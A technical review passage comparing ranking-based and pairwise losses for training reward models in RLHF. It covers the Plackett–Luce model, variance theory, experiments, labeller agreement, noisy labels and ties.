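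Findings about temperature from image and text embeddings don't directly apply to reward models. Embedding models usually compare items by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature limits how confident the softmax can become. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the positive has similarity C and every negative has −C. When τ = 0.25 and C is 1, its best possible value, the gradient is about 0.003 with one negative but 0.04 with fifteen, so a temperature that suits short lists can be wrong for long ones.

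A reward model's score has no such limits. If training divides the scores by 2, the network can learn scores twice as large and produce the same probabilities. The temperature therefore affects how training begins and how large the final scores are, but not which preferences the model can represent. The size of the scores still matters in PPO, because doubling them with β fixed halves the relative strength of the penalty.

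### Order among the losers and the size of the gaps

The one-against-the-rest loss doesn't depend on how the labeller ordered B, C and D, so it would also be 1.44 for the order A, D, C, B. It pushes C's score down even though C beat D. Training only on such choices gives a reward model no direct evidence about which of two mediocre answers is better, and PPO needs that comparison whenever the language model's responses to a prompt are all mediocre.

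The Plackett–Luce loss uses the complete order but not how much better one response is than the next. If a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D, the loss is the same function of the scores whether A is excellent and the other three are poor or all four are almost equally good. The fitted scores will have gaps of different sizes, but these come from how consistently labellers order similar responses across the data, as with the pairwise loss.

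*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) give the same formula, which uses only the order in which the labeller ranked the responses. However, the Agentic AI guide says that rankings also capture relative margins, such as how much better the first response is than the third, and the System 1 guide says much the same of the Plackett–Luce model.

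A loss can account for how much better one response is than another only if the labels record it. ListNet, an older loss that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes, replaces the single preferred response with a target probability for each response. If tⱼ is the target for response j, the loss is −Σ tⱼ log pⱼ and the gradient on each score is pⱼ − tⱼ. A developer with numerical ratings can set A's target to 0.9 if A is rated far above the rest, or make the targets nearly equal if the ratings are close. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded comparisons and learns the boundaries between grades from the data instead of fixing a margin for each grade by hand.

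### Do these losses learn an absolute scale?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes the stronger claim that pairwise models learn only differences in reward, whereas listwise models learn an "absolute reward scale". If this were true, it would be a good reason to prefer rankings, because a score of 3 would mean the same thing for every prompt.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the losses in this section. They consist of softmaxes, in which the constant cancels, as it does in the pairwise loss. If the scores in the example were 11, 12, 10 and 9, the Plackett–Luce loss would still be 1.92. Sargood and colleagues also state that rankings determine a reward only up to an additive constant.

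"Scale" might instead refer to the spread of the scores, but the pairwise loss determines that too, so neither reading gives rankings an advantage.

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from medical statistics. The Plackett–Luce probability has the same form as the partial likelihood of the Cox model, which statisticians use to study survival times. A baseline rate common to all patients cancels out of that likelihood, just as the added constant does here. Estimating absolute quality requires ratings of individual responses, much as estimating the baseline requires the actual survival times.

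Methods that aim for absolute scores add information of this kind. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen et al., 2026) uses labels for the quality level of individual responses, and reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% above earlier reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead applies the Plackett–Luce model to a ranking of comparisons, ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest using signals such as how quickly the labeller answered. Each item in the ranking is the difference between two responses' scores, and a virtual item fixed at zero sits at the bottom. This gives a difference of zero a definite meaning, but the score of a single response still has no fixed zero point.

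Comparing responses to different prompts could put their rewards on a common scale. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse the Plackett–Luce loss mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and note that their results extend to lists in which every response answers a different prompt. A labeller would then have to decide, for instance, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a piece of tax advice answers another. With enough such judgements, only one constant would remain free for the whole dataset.

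### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines standard InfoNCE as drawing negatives independently from other data points, so nobody has to supply them. A reward model could similarly treat responses to other prompts as extra negatives. In a batch of 64 prompts with four responses each, every prompt would have 252 extra negatives that need no labelling.

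Negatives borrowed from other prompts are easy to recognize by their subject. If the prompt asks how to repair a bicycle, a response about medieval trade loses whether or not it is well written. The network can therefore lower the loss by learning to judge relevance rather than quality. Early in training, these negatives could account for most of the signal. If all scores are still equal and a prompt has three competing responses of its own and 252 borrowed ones, the borrowed responses receive about 99% of the downward push. Once the network can recognize them, their scores fall and they contribute almost nothing.

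The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues support this too, since negatives from the same recording gave better features. Telling apart responses to the same prompt requires attention to accuracy, clarity and whatever else the labeller cared about. This is an argument by analogy, since the experiments did not test reward models.

Borrowed negatives also lack a human judgement. A short reply such as a request for more detail might suit many prompts, but the loss would count it as wrong for all but one. They take more compute too. An embedding model encodes each text once and compares the encodings with fast multiplications, but a reward model reads the prompt and response together, so scoring all 256 responses against all 64 prompts would take 16,384 forward passes instead of 256.

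Responses borrowed from other prompts may still have a limited use. Relevance is part of quality, and a reward model trained only with on-topic responses may score an off-topic one unpredictably. A few borrowed responses could guard against this without dominating the loss.

### Near-duplicates and independence from other candidates

The Plackett–Luce model and the one-against-the-rest loss both assume that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the list. Dividing one softmax probability by another removes the denominator:

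P(i first) / P(j first) = exp(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It often fails for text, because two responses can say the same thing in different words. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates this with the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to the list shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but a softmax lowers the probability of "dog" anyway.

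For example, suppose half of the labellers prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and that cat lovers choose between "cat" and "feline" at random. Labellers split evenly when they compare only "dog" with "cat". But when all three words are listed, "dog" comes first half of the time, and "cat" and "feline" each come first a quarter of the time. The one-against-the-rest loss fits these proportions by giving "dog" a score log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than "cat", so the model predicts that 67% of people prefer "dog" to "cat".

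The Plackett–Luce loss errs in the opposite direction. It counts one win for "dog" when "dog" ranks first, but two losses when it ranks last, to "cat" and then to "feline". Let u be the strength of "dog" relative to each of the other words, where strength is the exponential of the score. Setting the gradient of the average loss to zero gives 2u² + u − 2 = 0, so u ≈ 0.78, and the model predicts that only 44% prefer "dog" in a pairwise comparison. Splitting the same rankings into pairs gives the correct 50%, because "dog" beats each of the other words half the time.

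Using pairs does not solve the problem in general, because the Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption about choices. *RLHF and IIA* warns that estimates based on this assumption can reward a language model for producing undesirable messages. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-copies of existing responses can substantially change the standard RLHF estimate of the reward function. Nagpal expects errors wherever groups of labellers disagree, for example on polarizing subjects, since one score per response cannot describe the preferences of two opposed groups.

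Reward model data is likely to contain near-duplicates because a single language model often writes all the responses to a prompt. Adding an exact copy of B to the running example lowers the probability of choosing A first from 0.237 to 0.144 and raises the one-against-the-rest loss from 1.44 to 1.94, although the labeller has expressed no new opinion. B and its copy together receive 92% of the downward push. Developers can reduce this effect by removing near-copies before labelling or by sampling the responses from several models.

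## What theory and experiments say about rankings against pairs

Papers that compare rankings with pairs address two questions. The first is whether a labeller should rank four responses to a prompt or compare only two. The second is whether, once a labeller has ranked four responses, training should use the Plackett–Luce loss on the whole ranking or a pairwise loss on the six pairs it contains. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings but trained the reward model on pairs. A reward model trained on whole rankings may beat one trained on single comparisons only because it had more judgements to learn from, so a test of the loss has to give both models the same rankings.

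Researchers can also turn pairwise labels into rankings. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds ranked lists of recorded behaviour from the same three-valued labels that pairwise methods use.

### Why the Plackett–Luce estimate has lower variance

Zhu and colleagues compare the two losses mathematically, on the same rankings. They assume that the true reward is linear,

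r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ(x, y) is a known vector of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is the vector to learn. In a language model, φ would be the hidden state at the last token, and training would change only the final linear layer. They also assume that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. One estimator picks the θ that minimizes the Plackett–Luce loss over n rankings, and the other picks the θ that minimizes the pairwise loss over all the pairs in those rankings.

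Both estimates converge to the true θ with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), but only in the directions in which the compared responses differ. The comparisons carry no information about other directions. The bound for the Plackett–Luce estimator contains an extra factor that grows with K, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof. They show that the Plackett–Luce estimate has the lower variance when n is large.

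To see why, suppose θ is a single number. Let G be the gradient of the loss from one ranking, taken at the true θ, and let H be the average curvature of the loss there. Close to the true value, the average loss is roughly a parabola with curvature H. Random variation in the gradients moves its lowest point away from the truth by the average of G divided by H. The average of n independent gradients has variance Var(G)/n, so

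variance of the estimate ≈ Var(G) / (n · H²)

G averages zero for both losses. This holds for the pairwise loss because every pair inside a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model. So neither estimator is systematically wrong, and they differ only in variance.

When a loss is the negative logarithm of the true probability of the data, Var(G) = H by a standard identity. The estimator's variance is then 1/(nH), and no other well-behaved estimator has lower variance in large samples. The Plackett–Luce loss meets this condition. The pairwise loss would too if the pairs were independent, but pairs from the same ranking are correlated. Their gradients tend to push a response's score in the same direction, which makes Var(G) larger than H.

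The size of the effect is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good, so that every order is equally likely. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the responses' features and their mean. With four responses, the summed pairwise loss has H = S and Var(G) = 5S/3, which gives a variance of about 1.67/(nS). The Plackett–Luce loss has H = Var(G) = 23S/36, which gives about 1.57/(nS). Splitting the rankings into pairs therefore takes about 6.5% more rankings to reach the same precision. With nine responses it takes about 14% more. (The information matrix printed in the paper counts each pair of responses twice and needs a factor of one half to give these figures.)

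Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation, drawing the features and the true θ from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They tested rankings of four and nine items, with 10 to 500 samples. Both estimates converged, but the Plackett–Luce estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine items. They plot the errors but don't give the numerical values.

With either loss, a better estimate of θ does not guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data there is. The remedy is to lower the scores of responses that have few similar examples in the training data. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty in PPO as serving this purpose.

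### How much the data contribute

The same calculation can compare rankings with other kinds of label. For each labelling method, the table shows how many prompts with one random comparison each would give the same precision as one prompt labelled that way, again for equally good responses.

| Label and loss | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of two random responses | 1 | 1 |
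| Best response only, one-against-the-rest loss | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce loss | 3.8 | 12.3 |

Ranking four responses to a prompt gives 3.6 times as much information as comparing two, even if training then splits the ranking into pairs. Using the Plackett–Luce loss instead adds only about 6% to that. These figures would change if some responses were clearly better than others, because a comparison with a predictable result provides little information. They also don't account for the labeller's time.

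Picking only the best response is worth less than two single comparisons, however long the list. Work on bandit problems, in which a learner chooses what to compare next, reaches a similar conclusion. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), the learner repeatedly picks k items out of n and tries to find one close to the best. If it sees only the winner each time, the number of queries it needs in the worst case grows at the same rate for any k, so large groups have no advantage over pairs. Saha and Gopalan (2019) show in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* that seeing a ranking of the top m items cuts the number of queries needed by a factor of m.

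*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) makes a practical version of this argument for robotics. A person first demonstrates a task, then ranks the demonstration against two movements generated by the system. Asking only for the best of the three would waste what the person knows about the other two. If the three were equally good, the full ranking would carry 1.75 times as much information as the best choice alone.

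Palan and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car, a lunar lander and a robot arm. In simulation, it learned significantly more efficiently than a standard method that learns from comparisons of two movements at a time. But their method also starts from a rough estimate of the reward based on demonstrations, so this result doesn't show how much the rankings contributed.

There are also options between pairs and whole rankings. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* describes a series of increasingly complex ways to break up a ranking. The more complex ones take more computation but need less data for the same accuracy.

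### Where the theory stops applying to neural networks

Several assumptions in Zhu and colleagues' analysis fail for a fully trained reward model. Their main results hold the features φ fixed, and an appendix treats nonlinear rewards. In practice, training changes the whole network, so the features change along with the final layer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and list it as an open question.

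The variance formula also holds only when there are many more rankings than parameters and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. InstructGPT's reward model had far more parameters than rankings, and the usual single pass over the data stops short of the minimum. When training stops short, the resulting model depends heavily on the learning rate and on which responses get the largest gradients early in training. The Plackett–Luce loss's stronger emphasis on hard negatives could therefore affect the model more than a 6% difference in efficiency, either improving or worsening it.

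Finally, the comparison is valid only if people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. Otherwise, the two losses generally converge to different scores, and lower variance may mean only that the estimate converges faster to a wrong value. For example, more rankings would not correct the Plackett–Luce loss's error with the near-duplicates "cat" and "feline".

### Choosing which responses to rank

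Zhu and colleagues take the responses as given, whereas Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, let the learner choose them. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the learner selects up to K responses from a larger pool, and a labeller ranks them. The goal is a policy whose chosen response has a true reward close to the best available. Both papers assume a linear reward and Plackett–Luce rankings.

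Earlier error bounds for this kind of problem got worse as K grew, which makes little sense when a ranking of K responses contains every shorter ranking within it. Lee, Yi and Oh prove a bound that improves. If every round has K responses, its main term is proportional to

d / √(K · T)

so quadrupling the length of the rankings helps as much as quadrupling the number of rounds. They also prove that no method can do better than a rate of d / (K√T), so the best possible gain from longer rankings lies somewhere between √K and K.

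The guarantee depends on how the learner chooses the responses. The algorithm starts with the pair whose comparison would be most informative, given its current uncertainty. It then adds responses one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty across the set does not fall. The main term of the bound is the same for the Plackett–Luce loss and for splitting into pairs, so the benefit of longer rankings comes from the data. A smaller term, which shrinks as T grows, is better for pairs by a factor of K⁴.

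The algorithm did better with pairs in their synthetic experiment, which had 100 prompts, 100 possible responses and five features. After 200 rounds with rankings of up to five responses, the shortfall from the best reward, averaged over 20 runs, was 0.04 with the Plackett–Luce loss and 0.02 with pairs. The two versions differed in more than the loss, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues. The Plackett–Luce version chooses responses using an average over the rankings that the labeller might give, which it can only approximate, while the version with pairs calculates its criterion exactly. The two versions could therefore select different responses for labelling. Lee, Yi and Oh attribute the better result with pairs to the exact calculation.

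The two versions also update the estimate differently. Both take a small step for each part of the new ranking, whereas the estimators of Zhu and colleagues would refit all the past data after each round. For a ranking of five items, the version that uses pairs takes ten steps, one per pair. The version that uses the whole ranking takes four, one for each choice of the best remaining item, since the last item involves no choice.

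Their baselines better isolate the effect of the loss. When the learner picked five responses at random, the shortfall was 0.08 with the Plackett–Luce loss and 0.07 with pairs. Another baseline compared only two responses per round, which makes the two losses identical, yet its results still differed by 0.01 (0.14 against 0.13). A difference of this size can evidently arise by chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think the pairwise loss itself is better.

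Lee, Yi and Oh also tested longer rankings on two text datasets, using 5,000 prompts from each. One dataset had 100 candidate answers per prompt and the other had seven. They took features from the last hidden layer of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, and used an existing reward model in place of human labellers. Performance improved as the rankings grew from two answers to seven. They ran only the version with pairs on these texts, because it took less computation and had done better on the synthetic data, so the results don't show which loss works better on text.

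### Robot tasks with rankings by an AI model

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two losses more directly. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. During training, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of the scene by how close the task was to completion. A reward model learned from these rankings, and the arm's control policy learned from the reward model. One version used the Plackett–Luce loss, and the other split each ranking into all its pairs. Both versions collected four rankings per training iteration, using randomly chosen pictures.

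The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested each final policy 20 times on the task. The table shows average success rates ± standard errors.

| Task | Pictures ranked | Plackett–Luce | Split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 3 | 74% ± 11 | 83% ± 3 |
| Drawer | 4 | 86% ± 4 | 84% ± 9 |
| Drawer | 5 | 81% ± 10 | 89% ± 7 |
| Door | 3 | 40% ± 16 | 44% ± 19 |
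| Door | 4 | 48% ± 19 | 52% ± 16 |
| Door | 5 | 54% ± 13 | 47% ± 22 |
| Button | 3 | 22% ± 6 | 36% ± 13 |
| Button | 4 | 41% ± 18 | 45% ± 8 |
| Button | 5 | 26% ± 6 | 7% ± 4 |

Splitting into pairs had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons, and its overall average was 54% against 52%. None of the differences clearly exceeds the noise. The largest, for the button task with five pictures, has a p-value of 0.045 on its own and 0.405 after correcting for the nine comparisons. If the losses were equally good and the nine tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 37% of the time. Katkuri and colleagues still treat the button-task result as evidence that keeping the full ranking can help, although they advise caution.

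Five runs are too few to rule out a real difference either way. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one ranking of three pictures per iteration, the Plackett–Luce version succeeded 85% of the time from one starting point, while the pairwise version never succeeded. From another starting point, the Plackett–Luce version succeeded 15% of the time and the pairwise version 100%. Their average success rates were 49% and 55%, respectively. The two versions also learned from different rankings, because each policy produced its own pictures as it trained.

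The experiment also compared pairs with rankings as training data. Asking GPT-5.6 Luna about four pairs of pictures per iteration led to 89% on the drawer task, 39% on the door and 38% on the button. Asking it for four rankings of five pictures, which contain 40 pairs, and splitting them into those pairs led to 89%, 47% and 7%. Better reward models had little room to help on the drawer task, where a policy trained with the true reward reached only 86%, but they could have helped on the other two, where the true reward led to 100% and 88%. The extra comparisons made no consistent difference, contrary to the theory, but the noise is large enough to hide a substantial benefit.

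### Preferences that are almost certain

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, identify a weakness of both models that has nothing to do with the number of rankings. Suppose labellers compare P with R and R with Q, but never P with Q. The Bradley–Terry model fills the gap by adding score differences, which amounts to multiplying odds:

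odds(P over Q) = odds(P over R) × odds(R over Q)

If R is a poor response that beats Q only 2% of the time (odds of 1 to 49), the prediction for P against Q depends on exactly how often P beats R.

| P beats R | Odds of P over R | Predicted share preferring P to Q |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 49 to 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 99.5% |

A change of less than two percentage points in one probability moves the predicted one from 50% to near certainty. (Xu and Kankanhalli give 96% for the last row, but their formula gives 99.5%.) In the middle row, the prediction changes about 22 times as fast as the probability it depends on. This happens because P and Q both almost always beat R, so the prediction between them depends on how rarely each one loses to R.

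Such small differences are hard to detect from comparisons. In 100 comparisons with R, P would lose about twice if its true win rate were 98% and probably never if it were 99.99%. Training also does little to correct them, because once the model gives P a 99% chance against R, another win for P has a gradient of only 0.01. Two reward models that fit their training comparisons about equally well can therefore disagree completely about P and Q.

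Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether this happens in practice by training Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In every dataset, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time, while the share preferring the second to the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preference between those two changed from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which the researchers suggest may be due to existing biases in the language model or difficulties in training.

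They also prove a theorem from which they conclude that Plackett–Luce models of three or more items are more robust than the Bradley–Terry model. Katkuri and colleagues cite this as a theoretical advantage of the Plackett–Luce model. But the theorem compares the probability of a whole ranking under Plackett–Luce with the probability of a single preference under Bradley–Terry. A particular ranking of many items usually has a small probability, which has less room to change. Given the same scores, the two models make the same prediction about P and Q, so the table above applies to both.

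Rankings can still help as training data. A labeller who ranks P, Q and R together has to put P and Q in order, so the model no longer needs to infer that preference from their results against R. Splitting the ranking into pairs keeps this information, so the benefit does not depend on the loss. The model must still infer preferences between responses that no labeller has ranked together.

### Testing the losses on a language reward model

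None of these studies trains a language reward model with both losses on the same human rankings. Such a test would train two copies of one network, with the same initial parameters, on the same rankings in the same order. It would need to tune the learning rate separately for each loss, and both losses would need to give long and short rankings the same relative weight.

The test would need to be large, because the theory predicts only a small difference for rankings of four. If preference accuracy is near 70%, a test set of 2,000 independent comparisons measures it with a standard error of about one percentage point. Testing both models on the same comparisons reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but only repeated training can show how much the results vary from run to run.

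## Labelling effort, ties and noise in longer rankings

In theory, a ranking of four responses carries nearly four times as much information as a single comparison. That calculation leaves out the labeller's time and assumes that people judge a long list as accurately as a pair.

### What a labeller does

For InstructGPT, labellers first rated the quality of each response separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content. They then saw all the responses together on a final page and sorted them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, six found the work repetitive and seven did not.

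Labellers spend much of their effort reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. When they also marked specific passages in both answers, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. At 419 seconds per pair, comparing four answers in all six pairings would take 42 minutes, whereas reading each answer once at the same pace would take 14. Ranking the four would take between 14 and 42 minutes, because the labeller has to reread some answers.

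A labeller can avoid comparing every pair by inserting each new response into a sorted list, comparing it first with the middle response, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 5 comparisons for four responses and 21 for nine, while comparing every pair takes 6 and 36. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds its lists from successive comparisons, and 200 such labels gave better results on robot tasks than 1,000 labels on independent pairs. But each comparison depends on earlier answers, so several people can't work on the same list at once.

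### Speed and accuracy with longer lists

Few studies have measured how ranking a list compares with simpler judgements. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained annotators at Google pick the best of five summaries, then use a new interface to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Each stage covered 500 documents. Ranking took longer, and agreement about the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The annotators had used the old interface for six months, so unfamiliarity with the new one may explain much of the drop.

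Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a gain from judging more items at once. Ten reinforcement learning experts spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of robot clips and 21 minutes comparing two groups of clips at a time. The group method produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. One participant found it more mentally demanding. In simulations that used the same number of preferences from each method, however, algorithm-selected groups led to worse policies than pairs did. The advantage of group comparisons therefore seems to come partly from producing more preferences.

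The difficulty of ranking a long list also depends on the items. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), crowd workers sorted squares by size with perfect accuracy in groups of five and ten. Long answers are harder to compare than squares because workers have to remember them and can't take them in at a glance. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses only pairs because workers typically become less accurate when they compare many items at a time.

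Evidence on fatigue comes from tasks simpler than ranking. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling texts by sentiment. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 in late batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in those same batches. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort preference labels. Rankings could make this worse, since one tired labeller supplies all the pairs for a prompt.

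### How often people agree

The table shows how often people made the same choice. With two options and no ties, random choices would agree half the time.

| People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers | about 63% |
| InstructGPT's training labellers | 72.6% |
| Other labellers hired for InstructGPT | 77.3% |
| Safe RLHF's crowd workers, one overall judgement | 61.65% |
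| Safe RLHF's crowd workers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| Safe RLHF's crowd workers, safety only | 66.53% |
| The same people after three days | 68.0% |

Anthropic's agreement figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and is based on about 320 comparisons. The company chose its crowd workers mainly for their writing and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's training labellers for agreement with its researchers, but the separate group that took no screening test agreed with each other more often. The higher figures for InstructGPT don't show that ranking makes people more consistent, because the prompts, responses and instructions also differed.

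Some disagreement comes from combining several criteria in one judgement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement rose when crowd workers judged helpfulness and safety separately. People also contradict their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better.

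A simple model converts agreement into an error rate. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each person independently gets a share e of them wrong. Two people then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 72.6% implies that each person errs about 16% of the time, and agreement of 63% implies about 24%. Real errors are less evenly spread because close comparisons are harder, and some disagreements have no correct answer.

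### Finding doubtful labels by a vote

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (January 2024), researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere looked for doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the ten margins for each pair, where a margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, so the models gave a higher average score to the response that the labeller had rejected, even after training on that label.

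The researchers then compared the labels in a validation set with GPT-4's choices. For the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, GPT-4 agreed with the original label only 16.4% of the time. Agreement was 54.4% for pairs with margins near zero and 95.6% for the 500 pairs with the highest margins.

They also divided the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The models trained on the other tenths learned useful preferences, although the highest tenth did not produce the best model.

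A negative margin doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the ten models learned from the same data and could share a bias, for example towards longer answers. GPT-4 could share that bias too. A vote can also make a minority's genuine preference look like noise.

### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The most direct remedy is label flipping, which swaps the preferred and rejected responses in suspect pairs. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths improved the models trained on them. Since GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the most suspect labels, it would agree with 83.6% after flipping.

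Flipping is harder to apply to a ranking. Reversing only the preference between A and C in the order A, B, C, D creates a cycle. The pairwise loss can still use the pairs, but the Plackett–Luce loss needs an order. Swapping neighbours in the ranking avoids the cycle.

Label smoothing instead treats every label as slightly uncertain. With Δ for the score difference, as before, and α for a small number such as 0.1, the loss becomes

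loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(Δ) − α · log σ(−Δ)

This loss is smallest at Δ = log((1 − α)/α), which is about 2.2 for α = 0.1. When Δ is larger, training pushes the scores back together, which limits overconfidence. However, a wrong label keeps most of its influence. In the running example, where A, B, C and D score 1, 2, 0 and −1, smoothing reduces the push from the pair A and B only from 0.73 to 0.63.

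An adaptive margin uses the vote to treat pairs differently. If m is the average margin from the ten models, the loss is

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The printed formula puts the margin outside the sigmoid, where it would not affect training. A large positive m requires a wider gap. For A and D, which differ by 2, setting m = 2 raises the push from 0.12 to 0.50. A negative m weakens the push from a suspect label. With m = −2, the push from A and B falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The margin also passes on any mistakes the ten models share.

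The researchers report that these methods made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final language model. On the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the ordinary loss quickly approached zero while the model learned superficial patterns. Soft labels helped considerably on this data, but an adaptive margin alone helped little because the gaps were already large.

### One misplaced response

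Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, but the labeller misplaces one response. A pair is wrong if it reverses the correct order, and a Plackett–Luce choice is wrong if it selects a response when a better one is still available.

| Mistake | Recorded order | Wrong pairs | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swapped, such as C and D | A, B, D, C | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Worst response placed first | D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
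| Best response placed last | B, C, D, A | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C, D. If a labeller puts D first by mistake, all three pairs containing D are wrong. In the Plackett–Luce chain, only the first choice is wrong, because D is then removed from the list and the remaining choices, A over B and C and then B over C, are correct. If the labeller instead puts A last by mistake, A stays on the list and wrongly loses every choice, though the first choice still correctly puts B above C and D.

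The current scores determine how strongly each mistake affects training.

| Mistake and affected score | Six pairs, summed | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| D placed first: push on D | +2.56 | +0.97 |
| D with the correct order | −0.44 | −0.34 |
| A placed last: push on A | −1.88 | −1.78 |
| A with the correct order | +1.12 | +0.76 |

When a labeller wrongly places D first, the push in the wrong direction is 5.9 times as large as the correct one under the pairwise loss and 2.8 times as large under the Plackett–Luce loss. When a labeller wrongly places A last, the ratios are 1.7 and 2.3. The pairwise loss is therefore affected more than the Plackett–Luce loss when a labeller overrates a poor response, and less when a labeller underrates a good one.

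The asymmetry grows with the length of the list. If nine responses have equal scores, the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the top response's score up by 0.89 and the bottom one's down by 1.83. Splitting the ranking into pairs moves each by 4. So under the Plackett–Luce loss, a labeller who overlooks the merits of a long or technical answer could do more damage than one who falls for a fluent but wrong answer.

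Swapping C and D affects both losses equally, because the last Plackett–Luce choice is an ordinary comparison of two responses. Mistakes below first place don't affect the one-against-the-rest loss, but a wrong favourite makes the only choice it uses wrong. *Robust Plackett-Luce Model for k-ary Crowdsourced Preferences*, by Han, Pan and Tsang, proposes a more robust version of the Plackett–Luce model because noisy rankings from crowd workers degrade the usual models.

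### Ties

Labellers often see no clear difference between two responses. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), labellers marked 39 of 96 comparisons as equally good. People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were cases where one called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the tie rates of annotators comparing artworks ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

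The simplest way to handle ties is to drop the tied pairs. If a labeller ranks A first, ties B with C and puts D last, five of the six pairs remain. OpenAI dropped ties for InstructGPT, and Anthropic left out both ties and the weakest preferences. *EditScore* (2025), which covers reward models for image editing, uses rankings such as 3|12|45, where outputs 1 and 2 share second place and outputs 4 and 5 share third. It uses the eight pairs of outputs from different tiers and excludes the two tied pairs.

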